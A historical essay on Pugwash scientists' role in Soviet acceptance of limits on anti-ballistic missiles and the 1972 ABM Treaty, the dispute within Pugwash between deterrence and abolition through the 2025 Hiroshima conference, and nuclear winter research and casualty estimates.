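During a visit to London in February 1967, the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, discussed the arms race argument with the British prime minister and foreign secretary. The British let an American diplomat take notes from their record. The State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) reports Kosygin as saying that he fully understood how one side's defences stimulate the other side's offensive weapons. He also admitted that ABMs were very expensive and that he did not want to develop them.

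Kosygin objected on moral grounds to the American argument against building ABMs when offensive missiles were cheaper. He called this attitude "obscurantism and misanthropy" and asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way". If every country perfected its defences, he said, "mankind could live in peace". He also called for a clear programme to give up all nuclear weapons.

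Kosygin was thus appealing to common humanity against a proposal that Pugwash scientists had helped to spread. He also had national reasons. He repeatedly told the British that money saved on defences would go into offensive weapons, and the United States still had more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union. But his moral point was serious, and many people who knew nothing about missiles would have agreed with him.

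Kosygin met Johnson four months later in Glassboro, New Jersey. Johnson failed to persuade him, so Robert McNamara explained over lunch why missile defences would lead to an endless arms race, but Kosygin was plainly unconvinced. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, the explanation infuriated him because he thought it irresponsible and immoral to abandon defensive weapons while keeping offensive ones. The National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes him as "bemused". Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* (1968) adds that Kosygin wanted to discuss the Middle East and Vietnam before arms.

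In a letter of 4 August to the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, an American in Moscow described a conversation with Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador (National Security Archive, 1967). Dobrynin thought that McNamara had spoken in front of too many people, and said he had been much more convincing in private. He also indicated that the Soviet government had debated the matter at length, and that opponents of an agreement could raise technical arguments that a diplomat could not dispute. This suggests why Soviet leaders might have needed scientists. Millionshchikov could answer a general's arguments about radars and warheads, which Gromyko's staff could not do, although Shchukin had the expertise to challenge Millionshchikov's answers.

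### Moscow, December 1967

The study group met again that winter. In October Doty (1967) wrote to McNamara that, according to his Soviet contacts, Kosygin had cleared the meeting. Official talks probably could not start before the American election of 1968, but scientists could start on the technical questions. Doty admitted that he was not sure how his group's channel connected with decision-makers in Moscow. He also asked whom he should consult at the Pentagon so that the contacts would not harm American interests.

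On 5 December the American members discussed their trip with government officials. The National Security Archive's *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967) records that nearly all the Russia specialists thought the best result would be to bring the Soviet government to official talks. The delegation included Ruina, Jerome Wiesner and Henry Kissinger, whose secret exchanges with North Vietnam had ended in October. Millionshchikov led the Soviet side. Shchukin and Peter Kapitza, whose letter had got Bohr into trouble with Churchill in 1944, also attended.

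The record of the meeting is much better evidence than later memories. The National Security Archive's *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* (1967) records that Doty began by regretting that the two groups had had little close contact for three years. They had missed most of the period when Timerbaev's ministry was working out a policy. Doty then told the Soviet participants that mutual deterrence was an "unpleasant code by which to live", but that it had worked. To keep it stable, each side needed enough protected weapons to retaliate, and neither should be able to disarm the other by striking first.

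The Americans supported the arms race argument with an example from their own country, where engineers were designing missiles that could each carry several warheads to overwhelm interceptors cheaply. Shchukin asked whether the Americans really meant that Soviet ABMs had caused this. George Rathjens, another member of the group, said yes, and conceded that his country might be overreacting. Ruina added that the other side might mistake these missiles for preparations for a first strike. Meanwhile, the United States had decided to build a thin ABM system of its own. Ruina said it was mainly for defence against China, but that Soviet policy had made it hard for American opponents of ABMs to win the argument.

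Some of the Soviet scientists were unconvinced. Anatoly Blagonravov, a rocket specialist, thought that engineers would keep improving missiles whether or not anyone built defences, though he accepted that defences could affect the number of missiles. He also said everyone would welcome a perfect shield if one were possible. Shchukin still argued that improving defences was perfectly moral.

The American participants had also changed their position. Vladimir Khvostov, a Soviet historian, welcomed their willingness to discuss offensive and defensive weapons together, which he had not heard from them at Udaipur. Shchukin called it "interesting and hopeful". Spencer believes that the West influenced the East more than the reverse at Pugwash meetings, and this was probably true of missile defence. But the Soviet side had wanted to link the two kinds of weapon for years, and the eventual negotiations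 linked them.

Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet group, included ways of reducing ABM systems "and keeping them thin" in his agenda for the meeting. He was therefore willing to discuss limits by the end of 1967, while his government was still defending ABMs in public. On 1 July 1968 the US and Soviet governments announced that they would negotiate on both offensive and defensive weapons. Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia the following month, which delayed the talks for more than a year.

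According to British Pugwash, Millionshchikov first opposed ABMs in public at the 1969 Pugwash conference in Sochi. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki a month later. Moscow had agreed to negotiate the year before, so his speech probably reflected a change in Soviet policy that had already happened.

### What the treaty allowed

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It prohibited either country from defending its whole territory against ballistic missiles. Each side could have two ABM sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. Even 200 interceptors could have done little against the thousands of warheads each side had by then. The treaty did not provide for inspectors, and neither had the test ban of 1963. Satellites could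 see the large radars that an ABM system needed, so inspectors were not required to check compliance with the ABM Treaty.

In 1974 the two governments cut the number of permitted sites to one each. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow, and the United States chose a missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota. The U.S. Army declared the Grand Forks site fully operational in September 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to close it.

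A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. Both sides kept fitting missiles with multiple warheads, a practice that ABMs had helped to encourage. The Soviet stockpile grew from about 14,000 nuclear warheads of all kinds in 1972 to about 40,000 in 1986. Rani doubts that it would have grown much faster without the ABM Treaty, and argues that the treaty did little directly to slow the arms race because neither government was about to build a large shield anyway. In Rani's view, the treaty's main benefit was to improve relations and make later negotiations easier.

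### Whether the scientists made the difference

Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* makes the fullest case that American scientists persuaded influential Soviet ones, who then took the argument to their leaders. A review in *Physics Today* calls the book's broader argument "powerful". *Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989) credits Lev Artsimovich and Millionshchikov with helping to persuade their government. Kubbig (1998), who used sources that scholars had not examined systematically, calls the Pugwash scientists "icebreakers" and finds the conferences historically significant as a forum for communication, though with clear limits.

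Rani tested Evangelista's account by splitting it into separate claims about what unofficial talks can do.

| Claim about unofficial talks | Evidence that Rani finds in this case |
|---|---|
| They produce new policy ideas | None, since American scientists already had the idea |
| They change what participants want | Strong |
| Participants would not have changed their minds otherwise | Weak but positive |
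| Participants' advice changes government policy | Weak but positive |
| They let governments share information | None |
| They build relationships between participants | Strong |
| They advance solutions that both sides can accept | Weak but positive |

The evidence is weaker on how ideas passed from scientists to ministers. Millionshchikov and his colleagues had access to Brezhnev and Kosygin, but very little evidence survives of what the scientists told them. Evangelista relies on timing, noting that Soviet leaders came to understand the argument in the years when well-connected scientists were making it, and were using it themselves by the time of the talks. Rani replies that Soviet negotiators may have used American reasoning simply because it was the easiest way to reach a deal with Americans.

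Soviet leaders had other reasons to give up ABMs, including cost. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, lists the expense of the arms race among the pressures for restraint, along with memories of the Second World War and the approach of rough parity between the two arsenals. Kosygin also complained about the expense in London, but he defended ABMs in the same conversation, so cost cannot have been enough to decide the matter in 1967.

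Soviet leaders may also have doubted the technology. If Soviet engineers had told Brezhnev that no shield would work, he could have given it up with almost no military loss, whether or not he believed that shields were destabilising. Rani thinks it about equally likely that the leaders' technical advisers were all pessimistic and that some optimism remained. If some did remain, the scientists' argument would have mattered a great deal. However, some of the technical pessimism may also have come from the Pugwash conversations. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* describes a later letter in which Soviet scientists recalled that American physicists had convinced their senior colleagues that defences would be futile as well as harmful.

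Brezhnev and Kosygin also wanted some kind of arms control agreement to improve relations with Washington. This helps to explain why they signed in 1972, though they would hardly have given up a missile defense for better relations if they had expected it to work.

The hardest rival explanation to dismiss is that American officials persuaded Soviet officials directly. Foster, McNamara and the SALT negotiators made the strategic stability argument to them, and would have done so without Pugwash. Rani's best answer is that a Soviet scientist who had known Doty or Wiesner for years could trust that they really thought a limit would benefit both countries, but had less reason to trust an American defense secretary.

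Sakharov's case helps test Pugwash's influence, because he turned against missile defence without attending its meetings. In July 1967, a month after the Glassboro summit, he was still designing weapons in a closed city when he wrote to the Soviet leadership urging it to accept the American proposal for a joint halt. He also asked to publish an article on the subject, but the authorities refused. Artsimovich, too, seems to have had doubts before the Americans began their campaign. At the Cambridge meeting, Stone showed Millionshchikov an earlier remark by Artsimovich that defences might one day be worse than offences. Millionshchikov answered that Artsimovich always disagreed with everyone.

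The argument could therefore have reached Soviet scientists by other routes. But by Stone's account Sakharov worked it out only in 1967, three years after Millionshchikov accepted it. Evangelista thinks that the Soviet citizens who reached this view outside Pugwash were unusually independent and critical, as Sakharov certainly was. Pugwash probably brought the argument to more cautious men, and sooner. Sakharov was one of the country's most honoured weapons designers, yet the leadership turned him down, so expert advice alone was not enough to change Soviet policy in 1967.

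On 24 September 1972, four months after the signing, Millionshchikov drafted a report to the Academy's Presidium on fifteen years of Pugwash. He listed six agreements that he thought had come from Pugwash proposals, including the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the ABM Treaty and the SALT agreement on offensive missiles. The list covered most of the major arms control agreements of the period, but it is weak evidence of Pugwash's influence because he was trying to justify continued state support. His description of how Pugwash worked is more believable. He wrote that it brought together people who knew the problems well and could "unofficially inform" the government bodies responsible for them.

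The conferences and the study group very probably spread the argument among senior Soviet scientists earlier than would have happened otherwise, and they may have made it easier for Soviet leaders to accept American proposals. It is much less likely that the treaty depended on them. Kosygin knew the argument in 1967 and rejected it. By 1972 the Soviet Union had forces nearly equal to those of the United States, a disappointing missile defense system, and leaders who wanted an agreement.

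### Keeping the power to retaliate

In 1955 the Russell–Einstein Manifesto had asked governments to renounce war. In Moscow in 1967, Doty said that, regrettably, general and complete disarmament had not been a useful banner for dealing with the arms race. Evangelista and colleagues point out that the Americans wanted to limit ABMs so that each side could still threaten devastating retaliation, and that Soviet participants did not accept this logic at first. Pugwash had begun by warning people about hydrogen bombs, but by helping to limit ABMs it was helping to keep people vulnerable to those bombs. Some Pugwash members rejected deterrence altogether.

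Kennedy had supplied the national reasons for the test ban in 1963, but with missile defence the scientists supplied many of those reasons themselves. They wrote about retaliation and numbers of warheads, so a government could adopt their proposal without changing its reasons. The treaty's preamble says that nuclear war would be devastating for all mankind. But according to the National Security Archive, Nixon's senior officials valued the treaty because it could check the Soviet strategic threat.

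The scientists' reasoning was still broader than ordinary national strategy. McNamara had told the Senate in 1963 that the test ban would prolong the American lead. But an American who accepted the strategic stability argument had to want Soviet missiles to be safe from attack and accept that Soviet leaders needed confidence in those missiles.

A scientist who cared equally about people in both countries could defend this position with arithmetic. The expected number of deaths is the chance of a war multiplied by the number of people it would kill. A shield that halved the deaths in a war would still increase the expected deaths if it more than doubled the chance of war. Nobody could measure that chance, so the calculation will convince only someone who already accepts the argument about crises. Notes of a presidential meeting in *POTUS ABM Mtg JAN 1967* (1967) contain the stronger claim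 that ABMs would increase the casualties in a nuclear war because each side would overbuild to compensate. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) gives this claim some support. It shows that American planners meant to attack the Soviet defences themselves, so interceptors built to protect people would have drawn more bombs towards them.

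Limits on ABMs could also have prepared the way for disarmament. Wiesner told the Moscow meeting that he favoured cutting each side to a minimum deterrent of perhaps 100 to 200 rockets. At that level even a modest missile shield would be very destabilising, because it might stop most of a retaliatory strike, so governments would have to limit shields before making deep cuts. Wiesner thought that if they ever disarmed completely, a shield might become useful again as insurance against a country that had hidden a few weapons. His plan offered a path from deterrence to the aims of the manifesto, but neither government made deep cuts in the years after 1972.

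The treaty survived Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme in the 1980s and outlasted the Soviet Union. By 2001 American leaders were more worried about a few missiles from a smaller country than about a Russian attack. *Reversing the Tide* (Miller 2002), a Pugwash paper, records that on 27 August 2001 a contractor began clearing land at Fort Greely, Alaska, for a new missile defence site. That December President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice the treaty required, and the United States withdrew in June 2002.

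The Russian president, Vladimir Putin, saw the withdrawal as a "major blow" to the strategic balance and said it left him no choice but to improve Russia's offensive missiles. The scientists at Udaipur had predicted this reaction, although Putin had other reasons for wanting new missiles and an obvious interest in blaming Washington for them.

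## The dispute inside Pugwash over deterrence and abolition

American and Soviet scientists argued for limits on missile defence to preserve each side's power to retaliate. A group of Japanese physicists had objected to this reasoning since the early 1960s. They thought scientists who spoke for humanity could not start from a threat to kill a large part of it. Pugwash members still disagree about this, although the two camps now ask governments for many of the same things.

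### The Japanese objection

The physicists Hideki Yukawa, who had signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, and Sin-itiro Tomonaga attended the first Pugwash conference. With their colleague Shoichi Sakata, they led a group that challenged what Kurosaki (2011), in *Japanese Scientists and Pugwash*, calls the "intellectual hegemony" of deterrence theory in the organisation. According to Evangelista and colleagues, a later article by Kurosaki found that American and Soviet delegates took deterrence as the baseline for discussion in the 1960s. Some Japanese members thought that relying on nuclear weapons to prevent war came close to betraying the manifesto.

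The Japanese had little say over the agenda. Kraft and colleagues record that Japan and India shared a seat on the Continuing Committee, while the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had two each. Shoji Sawada, a physicist who survived the bombing of Hiroshima, thought the trouble had started even earlier. He told Morita (2009), in *The Lives of Two A-bomb Scientists, Part 4*, that the idea of "coexisting with atomic bombs" had already come up at the second conference, in 1958.

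In May 1962 Yukawa and Tomonaga held a meeting in Kyoto as a Japanese counterpart to Pugwash. Twenty-one people signed its statement, including the novelist Yasunari Kawabata. Mizukawa, in *Documenting Hiroshima 80 years after A-bombing*, quotes their two main arguments against deterrence. The first is that rivals who rely on retaliation will keep enlarging their power to retaliate, and so their capacity to wage war. The second is that they may start a war by misjudging each other's strength or the situation they are in.

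American strategists worried about both dangers too, but they hoped to reduce them by protecting missiles and limiting defences. The Kyoto signatories thought the dangers came with deterrence itself. The Cuban missile crisis, five months later, gave some support to both views. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba partly because the United States had many more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union, and his response was the kind of competition the signatories had described. But fear of nuclear war also helped to make Kennedy and Khrushchev compromise.

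Yukawa's group met again in May 1963, in Takehara, near Hiroshima. One of the chairmen, the physicist Yoshitaka Mimura, had suffered a head injury in the atomic bombing. The eleven participants wrote that a small number of policymakers were holding everyone in the world "hostage". Murray Gell-Mann used the same word when he explained why defending cities was destabilising. He and the Japanese participants agreed about how deterrence works, but he thought holding hostages kept the peace, while they thought it was wrong. Their complaint was strongest on behalf of people in countries without nuclear weapons, who had no say in American or Soviet policy.

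### The declaration of 1975

On 1 September 1975, at the end of an international meeting in Kyoto, Yukawa and Tomonaga (1975) attacked arms control as well as deterrence in *核抑止を超えて* ("Beyond Nuclear Deterrence"). They recalled that abolishing hydrogen bombs had looked like a practical first step towards peace in 1955, because there were not yet large numbers of nuclear weapons. Since then governments had signed several agreements, but the arms race had continued. They concluded that arms control could not solve the problem, because it assumed that nuclear deterrence could provide security, and that anyone who wanted real disarmament first had to give up the idea of deterrence.

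Yukawa and Tomonaga demanded that every government permanently and unconditionally renounce both the use of nuclear weapons and the threat to use them. A believer in deterrence could accept the manifesto's 1955 resolution but not this demand, since deterrence consists of such a threat. The demand was weak in practice because it did not require governments to give up the weapons at the same time, and a rival would hardly trust a promise never to use weapons that were still in their silos. Yukawa and Tomonaga also conceded that nuclear disarmament would be impossible without the right political, economic and social conditions, but they did not explain how a country could safely give up deterrence before those conditions existed.

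According to Sawada, the foreign participants at first received the text coolly. Tomonaga then suggested showing them a five-hour documentary about the atomic bombings, and the mood changed. Twenty-eight people eventually signed, including Yukawa and Tomonaga, but none came from the Soviet Union. Sawada concluded that even experts on nuclear weapons did not understand what the weapons do to people. He was recalling the event more than thirty years later, and the film may not have been all that persuaded the signers.

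The signatories included several people who had worked within deterrence. George Rathjens had argued in Moscow in 1967 for limiting missile defences, Bernard Feld had spent years trying to keep the US government's goodwill, and Herbert York had directed a weapons laboratory. The Indian strategist K. Subrahmanyam also signed, and in the late 1990s he led the group that drafted India's nuclear doctrine. Evidently, people could reject deterrence as a permanent system and still advise their governments on how to practise it.

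### The case for proposals that governments could accept

Many participants regarded deterrence as a necessary stage on the way to disarmament, which distressed their Japanese colleagues. They reasoned that scientists who refused to discuss retaliation would have nothing to offer the officials who planned it. The 1963 test ban spared many people from cancer because the American military found it acceptable, whereas a demand for abolition that year would not have saved anyone. The gradualists could therefore claim that, measured by lives saved, they served humanity as well as the abolitionists did.

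John Krige, one of the reviewers in Evangelista and colleagues, argues that the critics of nuclear weapons were not the only ones with moral motives, and that men such as York, who built the weapons, probably felt a moral duty to resist Soviet aggression.

The Japanese position was also open to the charge of free-riding, because Japan renounced nuclear weapons while American ones protected it. The scientists could answer that they also opposed their government's reliance on American weapons. Krige notes that Kurosaki does not examine how China's first nuclear test, in 1964, affected the physicists or Japanese public opinion, although a hostile neighbour with a bomb would have been a hard test of the physicists' view. *Kishida's Realism Diplomacy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds the same difficulty in recent Japanese policy, which tries to promote disarmament while strengthening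 deterrence against China and North Korea.

In 1975 the evidence favoured Yukawa and Tomonaga, since both superpowers were adding warheads under treaties that permitted it. The following decades gave the gradualists more support. Von Hippel calculates that the world's nuclear stockpiles have fallen by 85 percent from their mid-1980s peak, and governments that still relied on deterrence made nearly all of those cuts. But the United States and Russia have now stopped reducing their arsenals, with thousands of warheads each, roughly as the Japanese group would have predicted.

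### The return of abolition in the 1990s

After the Cold War, abolition became a respectable subject in Western capitals. In 1993 Pugwash published *A Nuclear-Weapon-Free World: Desirable? Feasible?*, which Rotblat edited with the physicists Jack Steinberger and Bhalchandra Udgaonkar. The study examined how to stop a country from hiding a few bombs or secretly building new ones, a problem the 1975 declaration had not addressed.

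Rotblat's own answer was "societal verification", under which every country would pass a law giving its citizens the right and the duty to report violations to an international authority. A secret weapons programme needs many scientists and technicians, and any of them could expose it, so their reports would add to what inspectors and satellites could find. But informers would be in most danger in the countries where they were most needed. Even a democracy can punish them severely, as when Israel imprisoned the technician Mordechai Vanunu for 18 years after he revealed its nuclear programme. Societal verification would make cheating riskier, but few defence ministers would rely on it for their country's security.

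In 1995 Rotblat and the Pugwash Conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize for working to reduce "the part played by nuclear arms in international politics" and eventually to abolish the weapons. This order of aims suited the gradualists. But in his Nobel lecture, Rotblat argued for abolishing nuclear weapons first and then war. He asked how the strongest and least threatened states could deny nuclear weapons to weaker ones if they needed the weapons for their own safety. He called for a treaty committing every nuclear state never to use the weapons first. Their only purpose would then be to deter other nuclear weapons, and governments could reduce them together to zero. He ended by asking his listeners to remember their humanity, but left out the manifesto's more disputed "and forget the rest".

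Sawada had helped organise that year's Pugwash conference in Hiroshima and persuade participants to visit the city's peace museum. According to Morita, people credit such efforts with helping to free Pugwash from deterrence theory. The visit may have affected those who went, but the 1993 study came before it, and Rotblat had already signed the 1975 declaration. The end of the Cold War probably mattered more, because it removed the rivalry that had made abolition look hopeless.

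The Australian government appointed the Canberra Commission on the Elimination of Nuclear Weapons, which reported in August 1996. Its 17 members included Rotblat, Robert McNamara and General Lee Butler, who had commanded American strategic nuclear forces until 1994. The commission argued that nobody could seriously expect states to keep nuclear weapons forever and never use them, by accident or by decision. It asked governments to begin by taking missiles off alert, storing warheads separately, ending tests and promising not to use nuclear weapons first.

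Critics could not dismiss a general as naive about strategy, and the Commission's first steps would have made everyone safer even without abolition. But the government that appointed the Commission lost office before it reported, and no nuclear power adopted a programme of elimination. The comprehensive test ban that opened for signature that September came out of negotiations that had begun before the Commission was set up.

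### The case against abolition

Abolition still has serious critics. In 2018 Mark Kramer, the editor of the *Journal of Cold War Studies*, published a special issue on the history of Pugwash. According to Evangelista and colleagues, he spent a third of his introductory note criticising the goal of a world without nuclear weapons, and the groups that pursued it, as "deeply misguided".

The best-known argument for this view is that deterrence has prevented war between great powers. Two world wars broke out within 25 years of each other before 1945, and none has since, despite a bitter rivalry and several crises. The record does not prove that nuclear weapons were responsible. If wars on this scale happened at random, once every 40 years on average, there would be about a 14 percent chance of going 80 years without one. American alliances, trade and the memory of the Second World War may also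 have helped. Still, the near certainty of losing their own capitals very likely made leaders more careful.

Whether deterrence is worth its danger depends on how often it fails. Suppose that without nuclear weapons a great-power war would kill 60 million people every 40 years, or 1.5 million a year on average. If a nuclear war would kill 2 billion, deterrence saves lives only if such a war happens less often than about once every 1,300 years. These figures are guesses. The comparison favours deterrence because it assumes that deterrence prevents every conventional war between great powers, and it leaves out the generations who would never be born if civilisation did not recover.

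It also favours abolition by assuming that nobody would rebuild the bombs. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 2009 that a disarmed world would contain many countries ready to rearm within weeks, each afraid that another would finish first. A crisis could then become a race in which the winner held a brief monopoly and had a strong reason to use it. The 1955 manifesto had used a similar argument to call for an end to war itself. Abolitionists have good grounds for saying that deterrence cannot be trusted for ever, but they have not shown that governments could safely give up all their nuclear weapons while they still expect to fight one another.

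### Hiroshima, November 2025

The years after the Canberra Commission were disappointing. When the conference returned to Hiroshima in 2005, the Pugwash council (2005) called the previous decade one of "missed opportunities", in which more countries had acquired nuclear weapons. At Nagasaki ten years later, it asked countries that depend on an ally's nuclear weapons to change their policies too, according to Chugoku Shimbun's *Pugwash Conference ends after issuing Nagasaki Declaration* (2015). *Pugwash 2015* (2015), a blog essay on that conference, complains that the organisation had never called for immediate abolition.

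The 63rd conference met in Hiroshima from 1 to 5 November 2025, eighty years after the bombing. The Japan Times (2025) reported about 190 participants from around 40 countries. The Pugwash programme (2025) listed a former Ukrainian foreign minister and a Russian analyst on the same panel. It also listed a former Israeli deputy national security adviser and Iran's deputy foreign minister in consecutive sessions, less than five months after their countries fought a war.

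On the last day, the council rejected deterrence outright in Pugwash's *Hiroshima Declaration 2025* (2025), writing that deterrence policies "offer no real security" and that ending reliance on nuclear weapons was both a moral duty and a strategic necessity. It asked states to adopt no-first-use policies and to promise never to use nuclear weapons against countries that have none. The declaration ended with the manifesto's appeal in full, including "and forget the rest".

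The conference's working group on disarmament, convened by an American and a Russian, took deterrence largely for granted. It recommended "deterrence reforms" (Weiss and Pirnavskaia 2025, *Working Group 1*). One was for the United States and Russia to stop planning to launch missiles on warning of an attack, which might be a false alarm, and instead wait until an attack had happened. Another was for the United States to strengthen its conventional forces against China so that it would not come to depend on nuclear weapons to make up for weakness. Yukawa and Tomonaga, by contrast, had asked countries to abandon this kind of planning.

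The group also drafted a passage for the declaration warning that a few hundred nuclear weapons could create conditions like those that killed the dinosaurs. The council left it out and wrote more generally that a nuclear war would destroy the future of humankind. This was probably wise, because the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs put far more soot into the air than a war on that scale would. Climate models of such a war do predict failed harvests and famine, which could kill billions of people.

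Other speakers took a position between the council and the working group. Yasuyoshi Komizo, a retired Japanese diplomat, recalled a 2018 statement that experts from the major nuclear powers had accepted. *Y. Komizo remarks at the Pugwash Conference Plenary Panel* (Komizo, 2025) quotes its conclusion that deterrence may sometimes help stability but is "a dangerous long-term basis for global security". Karen Hallberg, the secretary general of Pugwash, later cited a similar judgement by a group of Nobel laureates. This position is easier to defend than "no real security", because its supporters can accept that fear of retaliation has sometimes restrained governments.

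### Requests to the nuclear states after New START

The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, counting those on long-range missiles and those attributed to bombers. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe them for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. At Hiroshima, Komizo urged both governments to use that year to negotiate a successor.

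The treaty expired in February 2026. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026) reported the following month that the two countries had no framework for nuclear arms control. Together they hold some 11,000 warheads, about 90 percent of the world's 12,240, so the treaty had covered little more than a quarter of their weapons. But it covered the ones ready for use, and without it either country can legally load stored warheads onto missiles that have room for them.

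In a statement issued after the conference, Pugwash (2025) asked the nuclear states to cut their arsenals substantially in the short term and eliminate them in the longer term. By March 2026, its more detailed requests and those of the working group had received the following response.

| Request | Response |
|---|---|
| Keep limits on American and Russian forces | No treaty in force after February 2026 |
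| Adopt no first use | China has such a policy and has circulated a draft treaty; the United States and Russia have not adopted one |
| Put new missile defences on hold | The United States is pursuing Golden Dome, a missile shield partly based in space |
| Do not resume nuclear tests | Only North Korea has openly tested since 1998, but President Trump announced in 2025 that American testing would resume |
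| Repeat that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" | Five nuclear powers said so in January 2022, but have not repeated it jointly since Russia invaded Ukraine |
| Eliminate all nuclear weapons | Every nuclear state is modernising its forces |

Most of these requests are compatible with deterrence, so the poor response to them is more striking. A country can promise not to strike first and still threaten to retaliate. The working group thought such a promise would also lead to reductions, since many American and Russian weapons, especially missiles in fixed silos, exist for plans that involve striking first. No first use therefore appeals to both camps in Pugwash, but much less to governments that fear a stronger conventional army. Rivals may also doubt that a country would keep its promise in a war.

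The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace finds that nuclear states regard their weapons as indispensable to national security. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has gained many members, but Komizo acknowledged that they are all countries that do not depend on deterrence. He wanted the leaders of the nuclear states to hold a summit in Hiroshima or Nagasaki, arguing that past arms reductions came when leaders approached their opponents directly, even at the height of a confrontation.

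## Soviet policy in the 1980s

Pugwash members had long disagreed about whether to speak to governments in terms of deterrence or human survival. Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union from March 1985 until its collapse in 1991, spoke in terms of survival. Georgy Malenkov's rivals had attacked him for warning in similar terms in the 1950s, but Gorbachev told the Communist Party that common human values, beginning with survival, came before the interests of any class. Some of his arguments came from scientists, who by then had a new explanation of how a nuclear war could kill people in countries that were not bombed.

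### From burning cities to failed harvests

The 1955 manifesto had relied on fallout, but the evidence that fallout would cause worldwide harm was thin, and smoke turned out to be a better reason for alarm. A nuclear explosion over a city can start fires across many square kilometres, and burning oil, plastics and asphalt give off black soot. If the fires merge into a firestorm, air rushes in and a column of hot gas carries the soot upwards. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which lifts the particles further. Once they reach the stratosphere, above the rain, they can stay there for years while winds spread them around the world.

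By a rough calculation, 150 million tonnes of soot spread evenly over the Earth's 510 trillion square metres would let through about 13 percent of sunlight. That amount is only 0.29 grams per square metre, but a gram of fine soot can block the light falling on about seven square metres. Because the particles partly shade one another, the share that gets through is e^(−0.29 × 7). With 5 million tonnes, about 93 percent would get through.

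Land starts to cool within weeks, while the oceans cool more slowly and stay cold for longer. Less water evaporates, so less rain falls. Crops can fail even where the average temperature drops by only a few degrees, since one summer frost may kill them and a short growing season may end before the grain ripens. Countries that import food then lose imports as well as their own crops, because exporters with poor harvests keep what they have.

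Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out in 1982 that a nuclear war would produce huge clouds of smoke, mainly from forests. In *Nuclear winter* (1983), Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and the astronomer Carl Sagan calculated the effect on temperature, using models they had developed to study volcanic eruptions. They fed war scenarios into a model of how particles clump and fall, then fed the results into a model of how sunlight and heat pass through a column of air. In many simulated wars of several thousand megatons, average light fell to a few percent of normal and land temperatures fell to between −15 and −25 °C. Sagan wrote in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983) that the team had tried several dozen scenarios. One of the smallest used only 0.8 percent of the world's strategic megatonnage, all on cities.

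"Nuclear Winter: Global Consequences of Multiple Nuclear Explosions" (1983) modeled a single column of air over the middle of a continent, with no ocean to warm it, so it exaggerated the cooling near coasts. In Moscow, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov put 150 million tonnes of smoke into a three-dimensional model that included an ocean. Land temperatures in the model still fell far below freezing, though its grid was very coarse, with only two layers of atmosphere.

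### The dispute over size, and current estimates

Better modelling of the oceans made the most extreme predictions of cooling less severe. By 1986 two American climate scientists, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, expected a much milder cooling that journalists called "nuclear autumn". Modern models, which cover the whole stratosphere and run for a decade or more, have partly returned to the earlier, more severe predictions. Robock, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*, report that two of these models give similar results for a large war, in which 150 million tonnes of soot would keep much of the Northern Hemisphere below freezing in summer.

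Scientists still disagree about how much soot would get that high. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) finds that university and civilian government researchers mostly predict severe cooling, while researchers at the American weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interest in new weapons affects their judgement. Affiliation is a reason to check a result rather than to reject it. The National Security Archive (2024) described one exception to the pattern, an internal 1983 study from the Livermore weapons laboratory that predicted the Northern Hemisphere would lose at least 90 percent of its light and that land would cool by up to 30 °C.

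Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, criticises research on both sides of the nuclear winter debate. Outsiders cannot easily reproduce a Los Alamos study that disputes the severe effects, because its data and code are hard to obtain. Most of the studies that predict severe effects come from a few researchers who share the same simulations. Nobody knows how well a modern city would burn, and published estimates imply anything from no nuclear winter to a certain one. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) adds that uncertainty accumulates at every step, from the choice of targets to the response of food markets.

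The most widely cited estimates of deaths come from a 2022 study by Lili Xia and colleagues, which combined climate simulations with models of crops, fisheries and livestock.

| Soot in the stratosphere | War assumed | Killed by the explosions | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | India and Pakistan, 100 warheads of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 47 million tonnes | India and Pakistan, 500 warheads of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
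| 150 million tonnes | United States, its allies and Russia, 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The largest of these wars has a total yield of 440 megatons, about the same as all atmospheric nuclear tests combined. The tests caused no nuclear winter because, as Sagan explained, they took place years apart over deserts, tundra and coral atolls, where there was little to burn. The danger therefore depends much more on how many cities burn than on total yield.

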